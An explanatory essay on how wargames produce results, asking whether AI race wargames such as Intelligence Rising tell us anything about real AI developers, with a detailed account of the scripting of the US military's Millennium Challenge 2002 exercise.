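# Millennium Challenge 2002 and whether AI race wargames are evidence about real AI developers

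## How a wargame produces a result

In an AI race wargame, people play AI developers and governments that compete to build advanced AI. If a game ends with a treaty to slow the race and a company secretly breaking it, what have we learned about real companies?

That depends on what caused the breach. The result is player-driven if other choices would have changed it, as when the player in the company's seat chose to cheat but could as easily have complied. It is design-driven if the scenario, the rules and the people running the game made a breach likely under almost any choices. To tell which, one has to know how a game gets from its opening situation to a published finding.

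### Games, exercises and experiments

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces modern wargaming to Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions for representing tactical manoeuvres as a game. Peter Perla's book *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) gives a common definition, which Rubel's *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) adopts. Under this definition, a wargame is a model or simulation of warfare, without actual forces, in which players on opposing sides make decisions that shape events, and those events shape the players' next decisions. Perla's later wording from 2007, which appears in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Definitions*, refers to "a human player or players" instead of opposing sides. This allows games with one player or with several parties whose aims only partly conflict. AI race games need this broader definition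 because they usually have four or more parties.

This definition depends mainly on a loop in which a player decides, the situation changes as a result, and the player must decide again in the changed situation. A computer model that runs without players has no such loop, so Rubel does not count it as a wargame. He also argues that if an event produces only a record of what participants said, its findings do not deserve the same standing as a game's. A tabletop exercise is a wargame only when participants' answers change what happens next. Such a game is played mainly by discussing a scenario and usually takes hours rather than days. In other tabletop exercises, a facilitator describes an emergency and asks people what they would do, but nothing follows from their answers.

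Military planners use the word "exercise" on its own to mean something other than a wargame. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) gives Perla's definition alongside two from the US Naval War College. The College defines an exercise as a rehearsal of specific procedures with actual forces or assigned staff, and an experiment as a repeatable method for testing a hypothesis.

These activities support different claims. An exercise can show that a staff is able to carry out a procedure. An experiment becomes credible when people repeat it with one thing changed and see whether the outcome changes. Rubel points out that most wargames are run only once, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns that different players will make different choices even from the same starting situation. Mixing these types of activity can cause problems, because what one needs may undermine another. Anderson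 and Dilegge count this mixing among the faults of the US military's Millennium Challenge 2002, in which Anderson played on the opposing side.

### Red, Blue and the control cell

In military games, Blue is one's own force and Red is the opposing force. A control cell runs the game, rules on results and may intervene. Americans often call it the white cell, which can confuse British readers because in British usage white stands for diplomats, aid agencies and international bodies.

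In a hypothetical wargame, Blue must bring ten supply ships through a strait and Red holds the coast. Red's players decide to lay mines at night from fishing boats. The control cell considers how many mines such boats could carry, rolls a die to account for luck and rules that three ships sink. In free play, each side may choose any action open to the real actor and the result stands, so Blue has to carry on with seven ships. The game would instead be scripted if the control cell had decided beforehand that all ten ships would arrive on the second day, because the sponsor wanted to study a landing on the third. Red's mines would then have no effect. The sponsor may have a good reason for scripting, but a reader who learns only that the supplies arrived and the landing went ahead cannot tell whether the game was scripted.

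Many games fall in between. The U.S. Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* classifies games by who plays the opponent. In a one-sided game, the control cell plays the opponent from a prepared script. In a "1½-sided" game, the control cell makes up the opponent's moves during play to force particular decisions on the players. In a two-sided game, the opponent (Red) has its own players, and the rules range from restrictive to entirely free play.

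### One move, from scenario to report

The example of the company that breaks the treaty can show who decides what in a wargame. The move is invented, but the procedures around it come from two real games. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed the first, Intelligence Rising, to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The second is the tabletop exercise of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group.

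A designer writes the starting scenario before play begins, usually for a sponsor who has approved the game's aims. The AI Futures Project takes its game's opening from *AI 2027*, a scenario it published. The game starts in April 2027, when a US company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The designer has therefore decided on the theft and the close race before the players make any choices.

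The designer also writes the role briefs, which set out whom each player plays, what that actor wants and what it can do. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an eight-player forerunner of Intelligence Rising for which the designers prepared sheets on the organisations and the characters. The roles included the chief executive and the head of the AI lab at both Tencent and Alphabet. If the brief for the treaty-breaking company states that investors will replace a chief executive who falls behind a rival, part of the motive for cheating comes from the designer.

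The player then makes her own decision, though the rules limit her choices. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe a turn of Intelligence Rising in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. Each team may take two "policy actions", which it words freely, and it also divides its research effort among the branches of a fixed technology tree. All teams commit before they know what the others have done. A team may also keep an action secret, in which case the facilitator resolves it privately. The company can train a forbidden model in secret because the designers provided for secret moves.

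She can decide to cheat, but whether she gets away with it depends on adjudication, which means deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves. In a tabletop exercise, one facilitator often does all the control cell's work. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a notice from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance for one session of the AI Futures Project's game, describes a facilitator called "Reality" who plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is genuinely uncertain. (Other games rely on fixed rules, computer models or the shared opinion of the players.) In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator also decides how safe an advanced AI turns out to be. So if the treaty breach leads to a catastrophe, at least one ruling helped produce that result.

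The facilitator then describes the new situation and the game clock moves forward. At the Montréal session, a turn lasts about thirty minutes and covers one to three months of simulated time. The ruling now shapes everyone's later decisions, whether or not it was a good one. Rubel gives the example of an umpire who looks up a battle result in the wrong table. Every later decision that rests on that result is tainted, however sensible the player who made it.

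Someone also has to record what happened. At the U.S. Naval War College, players fill in move sheets with their actions, their reasons and the outcomes they intended. Data collectors sit in the room and summarise the discussion, commonly two to a team so that one can check the other. AI race games tend to keep fewer records. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising were encouraged to complete a form after each run (one complete playing of the game), and did so for 17 of the 43 runs that Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss. For about a quarter of the runs, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

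The last step is the report. At the Naval War College, analysts sort the notes into themes and aim to deliver their findings to the sponsor within two months. For Intelligence Rising, three facilitators each listed the lessons they had drawn from their own runs, then grouped the lists in a session led by a colleague who had not facilitated. The three had also helped design the game and write the paper, and they acknowledge "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions".

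The player who broke the treaty made one decision in this chain, and other people made the rest. Rubel considers the events of a game meaningless in themselves because the game was a simulation, so he asks the analyst to work out which combination of players' decisions and umpires' rulings produced each event. For the treaty, the analyst has to find out what the player knew, what else she could have done, and what the facilitator added.

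### Why every game needs some control

Most games would stall in the first turn without a control cell or a facilitator, so less interference does not always make a better game.

A run of Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and in that time the players may go from familiar AI to systems that transform society. Someone therefore has to cut short negotiations that real diplomats would continue for months, and say how much time has passed in the game.

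No scenario answers every question that players will ask. If a government team announces that it is nationalising an AI company, somebody must decide whether the law permits it, whether the staff stay and how long it takes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that their facilitators did not all resolve nationalisation in the same way.

Organisers can also introduce events outside the players' control. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a scenario about FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, the organisers introduced an equally capable competing model with few safety constraints and weights that anyone could download, and the players lost their leverage over the first developer. A real government could face such a surprise, but a game limited to the players' own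 moves could not have included it.

Whoever runs a wargame must decide how much to control it. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends as light a touch as possible in adjudication and warns that adjudicators can turn into a "dominant player". Rubel describes heavier control in games that run on umpires' judgement, where the control cell may decide that a certain situation must arise by a certain point, then work backwards to a plausible account of how the players' moves led there. He thinks such a game can still expose defects in a plan, but it cannot show who would win. He finds the practice most common in games meant for education, so a game's purpose matters to anyone who wants to use its result.

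### What AI race games are for

AI race games are used to teach, explore and advise, often at once. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Intelligence Rising "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes". Of their 43 runs between September 2020 and July 2024, university and other training courses arranged 13, think tanks and non-governmental organisations seven, and AI companies four. The AI Futures Project has run its game more than 30 times and uses it to inform its own thinking about the future. Its players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. RAND, a US research institute, has run hundreds of simulations to prepare policymakers and industry for artificial general intelligence, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. Not all of these concern a race. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws advice for policymakers from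 26 games about economic and social crises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies also rehearse crises, including a public revolt. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that such scenarios "are not treated as inevitable".

A single run can be enough when a wargame is used to explore possibilities. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that no one, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to him. An opponent in the game may think of one. If a player finds a loophole that a treaty's drafters overlooked, it is worth knowing about even if no one ever finds it again. But finding it doesn't show how often real companies would use it. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that a wargame can illustrate that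 something is plausible but cannot establish that it is probable.

Wargames have also produced reliable information, usually about things that do not depend on anyone's character. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were operating by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. Planners could check this finding about ships and timetables against the actual transports, but there is no similar way to check a game's finding that an AI company would cheat on a treaty.

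NATO divides wargames into learning games and analytical ones. The two overlap, but the American wargamer Francis McHugh advised in 1966 that a designer should pick one as the primary aim. A teacher wants every class to run into the problem that the lesson is about, while an analyst needs a game that could have ended differently. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in most runs of Intelligence Rising, the companies' progress outpaced the governments' ability to plan for it and govern it. They also write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. This design works well as a lesson for officials, but it makes the result much weaker evidence about governments. The result is still some evidence, since the players could have regulated sooner and mostly did not, but the designers and the facilitator determined how early they had to act.

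## What happened in Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US military spent three weeks running Millennium Challenge 2002, which combined a computer wargame with live manoeuvres. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red and sank much of Blue's fleet within days. Control returned most of the ships to the game and soon began giving Red's forces their orders. Unlike most wargames, this one left enough records for an outsider to trace which results came from the players and which came from Control.

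Most of the written record comes from Van Riper. He dated his report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, 12 August 2002, three days before the exercise ended. The Pentagon kept it secret for more than two decades. Nate Jones requested it in 2013 while working at the National Security Archive, a nonprofit that presses for the release of government records. According to the National Security Archive (2024), five agencies reviewed the document and the Pentagon took eleven years to release it in part. Van Riper was involved in the dispute he describes, so his account may be biased, but he reproduces control's messages to Red's staff and usually gives control's reason for a decision next to his objection.

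Two other accounts provide a check. On 17 September 2002, General William Kernan, who headed the command that ran the exercise, and Major General Dean Cash, who directed its experiments, took reporters' questions. The Pentagon published the transcript as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) draws on interviews with most of the senior officials and on the command's 752-page final report.

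### The concepts under test

Congress ordered the exercise to explore what US forces would face in war after 2010. Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that tested new ways for the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines to fight together, spent two years preparing it. The exercise ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, according to the Department of Defense (2002). Myers, an analyst at the command, writes in *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) that it cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people at 25 locations. The command planned to spend about half of that year's $103 million experimentation budget on the exercise, while the services paid for the forces they sent, according to *Military Transformation* (2002) by GAO, the auditor of Congress.

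The exercise mainly tested "rapid decisive operations", the idea that US forces could beat a regional enemy in weeks instead of months by targeting what its leaders most depended on and spending less effort on wearing down its army. Two other concepts were supposed to make this possible. "Operational net assessment" was a database, supported by analysts, that described the enemy as a system of political, economic and military links so that a commander could see which action would cause which effect. "Effects-based operations" meant choosing military, diplomatic or economic actions based on those effects. According to Myers, the hypothesis was that a better headquarters using both concepts would allow the US force of 2007 to carry out rapid decisive operations against a determined enemy of that year.

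A game could in principle produce evidence against that hypothesis. But the command's analysis plan, in the wording Van Riper copied from it, defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, which did not include rejecting it. Cash described a different attitude to reporters in September. He said he wanted a concept to fail and worked hard to make it fail, so that his staff could document why.

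The scenario was set in 2007 around the Persian Gulf. A weak, US-backed government had lost control of a general who held more than half of the country and sheltered several terrorist groups. His forces also held four disputed islands in the Strait of Hormuz. Van Riper played the general, and a diplomat played the country's Supreme Leader. Most participants thought the country was Iraq or Iran.

Zenko counts about 350 players on Blue's side, under Army Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, and 90 on Red's. Retired Army General Gary Luck led control, which the documents call the Joint Exercise Control Group. Air Force Brigadier General Jim Smith was the exercise director. Much of the fighting was simulated in 42 linked computer models, but real paratroopers, Marines and ships carried out some of Blue's moves at nine sites. Using live forces meant the game had to keep to a schedule. Kernan told reporters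 that he had the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours.

### The promise of free play

Van Riper had played the enemy for the same command a year earlier, in an experiment called Unified Vision 2001. His country was landlocked and had 21 ballistic missiles buried deep underground. At a crucial point, the controllers told him that Blue had destroyed all 21, although Blue's commander had never learned where they were. The controllers had assumed that future American sensors would find them. So the most important event of that engagement did not result from a decision by either side's players.

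The command then reported to Congress that Unified Vision had corroborated effects-based operations. Van Riper complained, and someone promised him that "next year will be a free play and honest exercise". Zenko, who tells this story, doesn't name the person who made the promise. Van Riper is probably the source for both the promise and the detail about the missiles.

Kernan's public promise is much better attested. On 18 July 2002, six days before the start, he told Pentagon reporters, "This is free play. The OPFOR has the ability to win here." (OPFOR means the opposing force, Red.) Sean Naylor quoted him in an Army Times story the next month, and Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) gives long extracts from that story. When a reporter raised free play again in September, Kernan said he had used the term "and I wished I hadn't".

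### Limits on Red before the first move

By then control had already settled several things that free play would have left to the players.

The two sides differed in the weapons they could use. Red's staff had to document every weapon they asked for, and they received only what the kind of country it represented could reasonably be expected to own. Blue had an airborne laser, two destroyers of a planned new class and missile interceptors that the Navy did not expect to receive until 2008. Van Riper calculated that Blue fired 67 more interceptors than would have existed even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. He advised the command to draw "absolutely no conclusions" from Blue's success against ballistic missiles. Zenko confirms more generally that Blue had weapons and communications that the Pentagon did not plan to field until well after 2007.

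Control also let Blue arrive unopposed. In the seventeen days between the last preparatory stage and the start of the exercise, a carrier group, an amphibious group, minesweepers and the first army and air units moved into the Gulf. Red had planned to attack them with mines and with missiles fired from unidentified merchant ships, but Control refused to allow it because Blue's staff could not revise their orders during that period. As a side effect that nobody seems to have intended, the fleet was already in the Gulf, close to Red's missiles, on the first day of play.

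The rule on night fighting changed several times. At first, Red could not begin any significant attack between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, because Blue had too few people to staff the simulation around the clock. Control rewrote the rule on 28 July and again before dawn on 29 July. The last version for land forces, which Van Riper copied out, reads "Red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may." Zenko describes the night rule as binding both sides equally, which does not fit that wording. He also quotes the command's final report, which acknowledges that the early rule changes caused confusion and may have given Blue an advantage.

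Control also restrained Red's diplomacy for the first two days. Van Riper wanted Blue to be unsure whether his general was a rebel or was secretly obeying the Supreme Leader. Control ruled that the general must plainly be a rogue, because the civilian officials playing Blue's diplomats had real jobs to do and could not work on the puzzle full time. The exercise director then reversed the ruling. Van Riper's report is the only source for this episode and for the refusal of the mines.

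### Why Red struck first

Van Riper attacked because he concluded that Blue was about to attack. In the report, he lists his reasons as things his character would have known, including several dated documents.

On 23 July, the day before play began, Blue sent Red a diplomatic note warning that US forces would use all necessary means to stop the general's troops from taking certain actions. Blue then issued a declaration, dated 25 July, giving the general until 10 a.m. US Eastern time on 27 July to meet eight demands. According to Zenko, the eighth was surrender. Van Riper expected the Americans to attack at the deadline. He had tried twice to open talks, without success. The real Bush administration had also announced that summer that it might strike threats before they matured, and Van Riper assumed that the Blue government of 2007 would do the same.

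On 26 July, Van Riper tested Blue's alertness by sending up about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use in the attack and keeping them over land. Blue did not react. Early the next morning, a second American amphibious group came through the strait. Van Riper writes that his general then "saw no option except to strike Blue first". The strike almost certainly took place on 27 July, because that decision is the last event on his list and the simulation logged Blue shooting down twelve Red ballistic missiles within thirteen minutes later that day.

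To hide the plan from Blue's electronic eavesdropping, Van Riper sent the most sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal pilots with lights instead of radio. His forces then fired missiles at the fleet from shore launchers, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft while boats loaded with explosives attacked. Zenko reports that the missiles quickly overwhelmed Aegis, the fleet's system for tracking and intercepting them, and Van Riper told him that it was over in "five, maybe ten minutes".

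Van Riper's own report says that Red's small boats, fishing fleet, mini-submarines and captured freighters "had minimal effects", and its table of losses counts missile hits. The attack has nevertheless become famous as a victory of speedboats over warships, an impression that early leaks encouraged. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (October 2002) described small boats that circled near the fleet until they seemed normal and then attacked on a code word in the call to prayer.

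The strike resulted largely from the players' decisions. Another Red commander could have waited for the deadline to pass or given in to some of the demands, and the fleet would have survived the day. Control also knowingly let the attack go ahead. Cash could see both sides' plans, and he told reporters that the surprise attack did not surprise him. According to Cash, Bell also had an inkling of it, but Blue's staff, who were using the new assessment tool, did not. The size of the losses, however, depended on how the models handled the ships and their defences, which the officials later said had been badly wrong.

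Kernan and Bell both confirmed Van Riper's claim that Blue's fleet was sunk. When a reporter put it to Kernan that the fleet was sunk at some point, he answered, "True, it was." Bell, who lost the ships, told Zenko that Red had "sunk my damn navy".

### How many ships Blue lost

The number of ships is harder to establish, because two people looked at the same missile hits and came to very different results.

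In Van Riper's report, a retired naval officer with thirty years' experience in surface ships reviewed the hits that the simulation had recorded and judged which ships were destroyed or out of action. He had commanded a group that trains sailors in damage control and firefighting. The ships he counted as lost included major combatants (the fleet's main fighting ships, such as cruisers) and four amphibious ships, which carry Marines and their landing craft. Control ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them major combatants or amphibious ships, so the losses could only have been supply ships and minor vessels.

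The report's table lists the expert's and control's assessments of each ship. The expert judged the Cleveland, an amphibious transport, to be out of action, while control ruled it damaged but still able to make 15 knots. He also judged several other ships out of action that control listed as fully operational.

The expert revised his findings once, after a later check showed that a fault in the linked models had kept Blue's interceptors from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When he removed every hit by such a missile, only one ship, the cruiser Antietam, came off his list. By his reckoning, this fault explains very little of the disaster, though officials also pointed to other faults.

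Journalists have published two totals, 16 and 19, and neither matches control's four.

| Account | Total | Ships it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Naval expert, in Van Riper's report | Separate classes for destroyed and out of action | Major combatants and four amphibious ships, later minus one cruiser |
| Control, in Van Riper's report | 4 destroyed | No major combatant and no amphibious ship |
| The Guardian, 2002, in Fabius Maximus | 16 sunk | The only aircraft carrier and two helicopter carriers |
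| Zenko, 2015 | 19 sunk | The carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships |

The figure of 16 comes from Julian Borger's interview with Van Riper for the Guardian in September 2002, which the Irish Times also ran under the title *When 'Saddam' won the war*. The later figure of 19 appears in Zenko's article and in Jones's Washington Post article, *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, in which he reported on the document he had finally obtained.

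Jones's version also explains most of the gap between 19 and four. He writes that control refloated all but four of the ships, so control's figure is the number that stayed sunk after the ruling, and the larger figures are the losses before it. The popular story that control brought back the whole fleet is therefore slightly wrong.

Removing the Antietam would account for one of the three ships separating the totals of 16 and 19. The other two may come from the expert's separate classes for ships destroyed and ships put out of action, because a writer who counts only the first class will get a lower total. Zenko counts five amphibious ships and the expert counts four, which suggests that they were not using quite the same list. The safest conclusion is that Red knocked out between 15 and 20 ships, including the carrier, and that control let four of the losses stand.

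Van Riper says control "re-engineered" the figure of four, working back from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to carry on. Kernan's recollection is similar. He told Zenko that Luck had phoned him with the news that Van Riper had "just slimed all of the ships". Live troops were waiting at Fort Bragg, at Fort Irwin and off San Diego to rehearse a landing by air and sea, so Kernan told control to refloat the ships. "I didn't have a lot of choice," he said. In both accounts, control made the ruling to keep the exercise on schedule, not as a better estimate of the damage.

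### Control takes over Red's command

Play continued after the refloating, and Blue, having learned from the first attack, fended off later ones. Control meanwhile refused other moves by Red. Red's staff asked to have terrorists shoot down an airliner carrying American forces on 27 July and a tanker aircraft on 28 July. Both events were on control's list of possible incidents. Control refused both, the first because the computer that tracked Blue's deployment was short of memory and could not stop or change its run. Van Riper's report is the only source for these two refusals.

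The decisive change came on 29 July. Van Riper told the Army Times that he gave his guidance for the day that morning, then found that Red's chief of staff, George Utter, had assembled the staff and was passing on instructions from Smith, the exercise director, that differed from his own. Utter, a retired Army colonel, turned Van Riper's decisions into orders in the simulation. He was also a full-time employee of Joint Forces Command, where Smith was his boss.

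According to Van Riper, Control's reason was that Blue had "not set conditions" for the landing. This meant that Blue had not yet destroyed enough of Red's defences for the parachute drop and the amphibious assault to succeed, and the live troops could not wait until it had. He writes that Smith and the senior mentor advising Blue set the main conditions on the battlefield for the rest of the exercise.

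Two messages from that day show how this worked. The first, from 4:10 p.m., lists Red's surviving air defences and coastal missiles and describes most of them as "illuminating", meaning their radars were on and Blue could find them. Under the plan, the batteries would keep their radars on for thirteen hours and absorb Blue's strikes. If enough of them survived to threaten the landing, Red's staff would turn them off during the following two hours. The writer wondered whether the number of coastal missiles exposed "may be overkill".

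In the second message, sent at 8:32 that evening, the writer reported working most of the day so that Blue could proceed. Control was "aligning numbers on the objectives" to set the ratio of Blue's troops to Red's. One missile site near the paratroopers' route was still active, and someone would probably have to switch it off.

Zenko adds that control forbade Red to fire at the Marines' V-22 aircraft or at C-130 troop transports. The evening message mentions exceptions "by system" to the night's rules for opening fire, which would be consistent with his account, but it does not name the aircraft. Van Riper supplied these messages, but control wrote them, and they are the strongest evidence in the file. They show that the exercise's design produced Blue's success against the air defences on those days.

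Van Riper took his complaint to Kernan, who told him, according to Zenko, that he was playing out of character. Van Riper then told the Red team to follow Utter's orders and stepped down after six days of play. He later told the Army Times that he had not wanted to leave Utter caught between two superiors. He stayed as an adviser for the remaining seventeen days and recorded what he saw.

### Chemical weapons

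On the day he lost command, Van Riper announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, on 30 July if Blue invaded the mainland. Smith refused to allow it. Red's staff asked again on 1 August under Utter, now the acting commander, and control refused. Two days later, the senior mentor on Blue's side took over deciding where Red's chemical weapons were.

The officials confirm this refusal, and accounts differ only on the reason. Smith told Van Riper at the time that a chemical attack did not suit the personality written for the general, and Cash later gave reporters the same explanation. Kernan told reporters that if Red had contaminated the landing area, Blue would have had to wait for the weather to clear it or go somewhere else, and it could do neither because the transports were available for only 36 hours. "So we basically said he can't do it right now," he said. Only Van Riper's report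 gives a third reason, for the second refusal, which was that Blue's response would have involved material too highly classified for the exercise.

Kernan's explanation is specific and easy to check against the schedule. The explanation about personality is weaker. Van Riper replies that he was working from a profile prepared by the command's own experimentation staff, in which the general was clearly willing to use chemical weapons if ground forces invaded his mainland. Only Van Riper describes that part of the profile, but if he is right, control overruled its own brief for the role.

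On 5 August, Bell chose to bomb the last site where Red stored its chemical warheads instead of risking more troops. Kernan and Cash told reporters about a strike, apparently this one, that would have spread the chemical agent and killed civilians. Kernan called the effects "horrific", and Cash said "we should've never allowed the strike". According to Van Riper, control ruled during the game that nobody had died and that the bombs had worked perfectly.

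### The scripted ending

By early August, control was fixing results in advance. Van Riper writes that it designed most encounters to produce the outcome it wanted, and that the overall result was settled by 31 July.

The clearest case is the assault on the four disputed islands. On 5 August, control told Red that Blue could not gather enough force to take all four. It told Red's staff to write a surrender of the troops on two islands, so that Blue would only have to plan an attack on the other two. Van Riper offers three possible explanations for Blue's shortfall, and does not claim it proves that Blue would have lost a real battle. The designers may have made Red too strong from the start, Blue's assessment tool may have failed to show where Blue should concentrate its forces, or the models may have calculated the earlier fighting wrongly and left Red with troops it should already have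 lost. The surrender hid which explanation was right, although one purpose of the exercise was to test how well the assessment tool worked.

A commando raid earlier in the exercise raises a similar problem, but people treated its result as a finding. Blue planned an operation against one of the terrorist groups, and in a review session on 1 August Bell cited it as a sign that operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the only source on this point, the information behind the plan had come directly from special forces staff inside control, not from the assessment database. Staff later "reversed-engineered" a link between the two. In September, Cash described a similar success to reporters, saying the assessment had persuaded the commander to go after two individuals instead of launching a large conventional attack, though he may have meant a different operation.

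The general's death was also scripted. Once it was clear that Blue was hunting him, Red's staff began entering his position in the simulation on 1 August, but Blue's surveillance could not find him there. From 5 August, control scripted his location each day, and for the final raid it arranged for him and the head of the terrorist group to be in one place. Blue's special forces killed him on 9 August, as planned. Cash confirmed that Blue "did take them out", referring to individuals it had targeted, and that the rogue commander lost much of his backing as a result. He did not mention how Blue had found them. Van Riper's report is the only source for the failed search and the scripted location, as it is for the surrender of the islands.

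Van Riper finished the report on 12 August and, by Zenko's account, gave six copies to senior officers at the command, none of whom replied. He also e-mailed colleagues about the exercise, and the Army Times had the story by 16 August, the day after play ended. By the end of play, Blue had destroyed Red's air and naval forces, secured the shipping lanes and captured or neutralised Red's chemical and biological weapons, but Red still held the southern mainland.

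In its final report, part of which is in the Hoover Institution's wargaming archive, the command called the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Zenko also found a passage in the report where the command conceded that it had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the scripting had ensured Blue's victory.

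## What the 2002 exercise did and did not show

Joint Forces Command conceded in its final report that it had scripted the ending, so the debate over Millennium Challenge is now mostly about what follows from that. Van Riper's admirers think Red proved the US fleet was vulnerable and that officials then suppressed the result. The officials say they were running an experiment that nobody was supposed to win. Neither side properly addresses two faults in the simulation that helped Red sink the fleet.

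### The charge of rigging

Van Riper went public in the Army Times story of 16 August 2002, which Fabius Maximus excerpts, saying that the command had "a predetermined end" and had scripted the exercise to reach it. His classified report is more measured. For almost every complaint, he rated how much the problem would distort an assessment of the concepts. He thought the repeated changes to the night rules would have a minimal effect, the slanted simulated news channel a minor one, and the ban on attacking Blue's arriving ships a moderate one. He reserved "very significant" for the scripting after 29 July, when Blue no longer faced an enemy who could think and adapt. He concluded that the command could present the event only as a training exercise that had perhaps helped to develop some procedures, and that any larger claim was "not credible".

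Most people remember the exercise for the refloating, but Van Riper complained much less about that than about the instructions for the new round, such as the order that Red must not shoot down any V-22s. In a passage from the newsletter Inside the Pentagon, reproduced by OODA Loop, he explains that he knew from earlier games that the controllers would reset the exercise, and that Red got ready for another round. Even *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), the harshest critique of his victory, from the naval history blog Naval Gazing, describes an early Red win followed by a reset as fairly common.

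A reset does not harm a test if the analysts keep the first result and Red stays free in the second round. Anderson and Dilegge write that control promised to note the earlier results in the analysis and never did, which seems too strong. According to Zenko, the command's final report did describe how Red caught Blue off guard, although Jones found that it rated the loss of a carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". Anderson and Dilegge also write that control restored the fleet several times and took weapons away from Red each time, but the other accounts describe one refloating. Van Riper does say that control kept overruling the models in the air and land fighting, and Anderson and Dilegge may have meant this.

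Red did not remain free to choose its own actions, although officials at first suggested otherwise. Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, Kernan's deputy, denied that anyone had "cooked" the books, and Kernan told reporters in September, "We did not preconceive anything." The final report became public in 2010, according to Zenko, or 2012, according to Jones. In it, the command wrote that the scripting had "established conditions in the exercise for transition operations", the phase that follows the fighting, so the command needed Blue to win partly in order to rehearse that phase.

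This shows that control fixed the outcome, but not whether it did so to make the concepts look good. The analysis plan had no category for rejecting the main concept, which is some evidence that it did, but the timetable alone explains many of control's decisions.

### Kernan's defence

At the Pentagon briefing of 17 September, Kernan said that Millennium Challenge was "first and foremost" an experiment and that people were judging it as an exercise. He distinguished the two much as the Naval War College does, and added that the organisers of an experiment have to make sure the situations they want to study arise. Red could think freely, he said, but nobody in an exercise or an experiment plays without constraints.

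Kernan said that in a real war, an American commander would keep weakening the enemy's defences for as long as necessary before landing troops. In the exercise, besides the 36-hour limit on the C-17 transports, he had only about 17 days and could use certain ships only during fixed periods, because the services needed their forces back for operations that had begun after the attacks of 11 September 2001. His staff could have stopped and rerun the episode if everything had been simulated, but not with paratroopers waiting beside real aircraft. Kernan said Van Riper did not know about some of these limits because he was concentrating on Red, and that from Red's position "an awful lot of what he had to say was valid".

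Kernan's best example is a raid that control forced on Blue. The command wanted to see what Bell and his staff would do if new intelligence revealed a threat. Events were moving too slowly to produce one, so control compressed the timetable and pushed Bell into a riskier operation than he would have chosen. Kernan said he cared less about whether Bell won than about whether he could gather the intelligence, make a decision and get a plan down to the units in time. Control can script the start of such a test without spoiling it.

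The main hypothesis, by contrast, was a claim about beating a determined opponent, which nobody can test while control is choosing the opponent's moves. The exercise also lacked the repetition that an experiment needs. Cash said his staff reviewed the concepts every day and sometimes asked whether they should recreate the conditions to find out why something had happened, but they could hardly repeat the landing. Kernan said he would prefer to do much of this work in simulation, where staff can rerun an event until they have the data they need.

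Kernan had drawn the distinction before the criticism. In *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, a story published before play began by DVIDS, the US military's media service, he stressed that this was an experiment and expected some of the things under test to fail. He also promised free play that month. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2002), a commentary from late August, pointed out that the Defense Department had called the event a wargame, an exercise and an experiment, "often in the same paragraph". Van Riper therefore had good reason to think he was in a contest.

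### Why the fleet was so easy to hit

At the same briefing, a reporter asked Kernan whether the loss of the fleet had taught him anything about the concepts. He answered by describing two faults in the simulation.

The first put the simulated ships in the wrong place. The simulation took their positions from real ships taking part in the landing off the American coast, which had to keep to set lanes to avoid interfering with commercial traffic. When the real ships entered the lanes, the simulated fleet jumped to match, putting ships that the Navy would have kept over the horizon within sight of the enemy's shore. "And that's about the time he attacked," Kernan said. Nobody had meant to do this, and the Navy told Kernan angrily that it never fights that way.

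The second fault concerned the ships' defences. The model that ran them, Joint Semi-Automated Forces, was built for conventional war at sea, but this scenario also filled the area with airliners and merchant ships. As soon as the operators switched on the self-defence systems, the simulated warships began attacking the civilian traffic, so the operators switched the systems off.

If Kernan was right, Red fired at ships that were too close to shore and could not fully defend themselves. Red's players still chose to attack and planned the attack well. But the design of the exercise helped determine how many ships they sank, just as it later determined how many of Red's missile batteries Blue destroyed. Most retellings leave this out. Zenko quotes other remarks from the same briefing but mentions neither fault, and neither does Jones.

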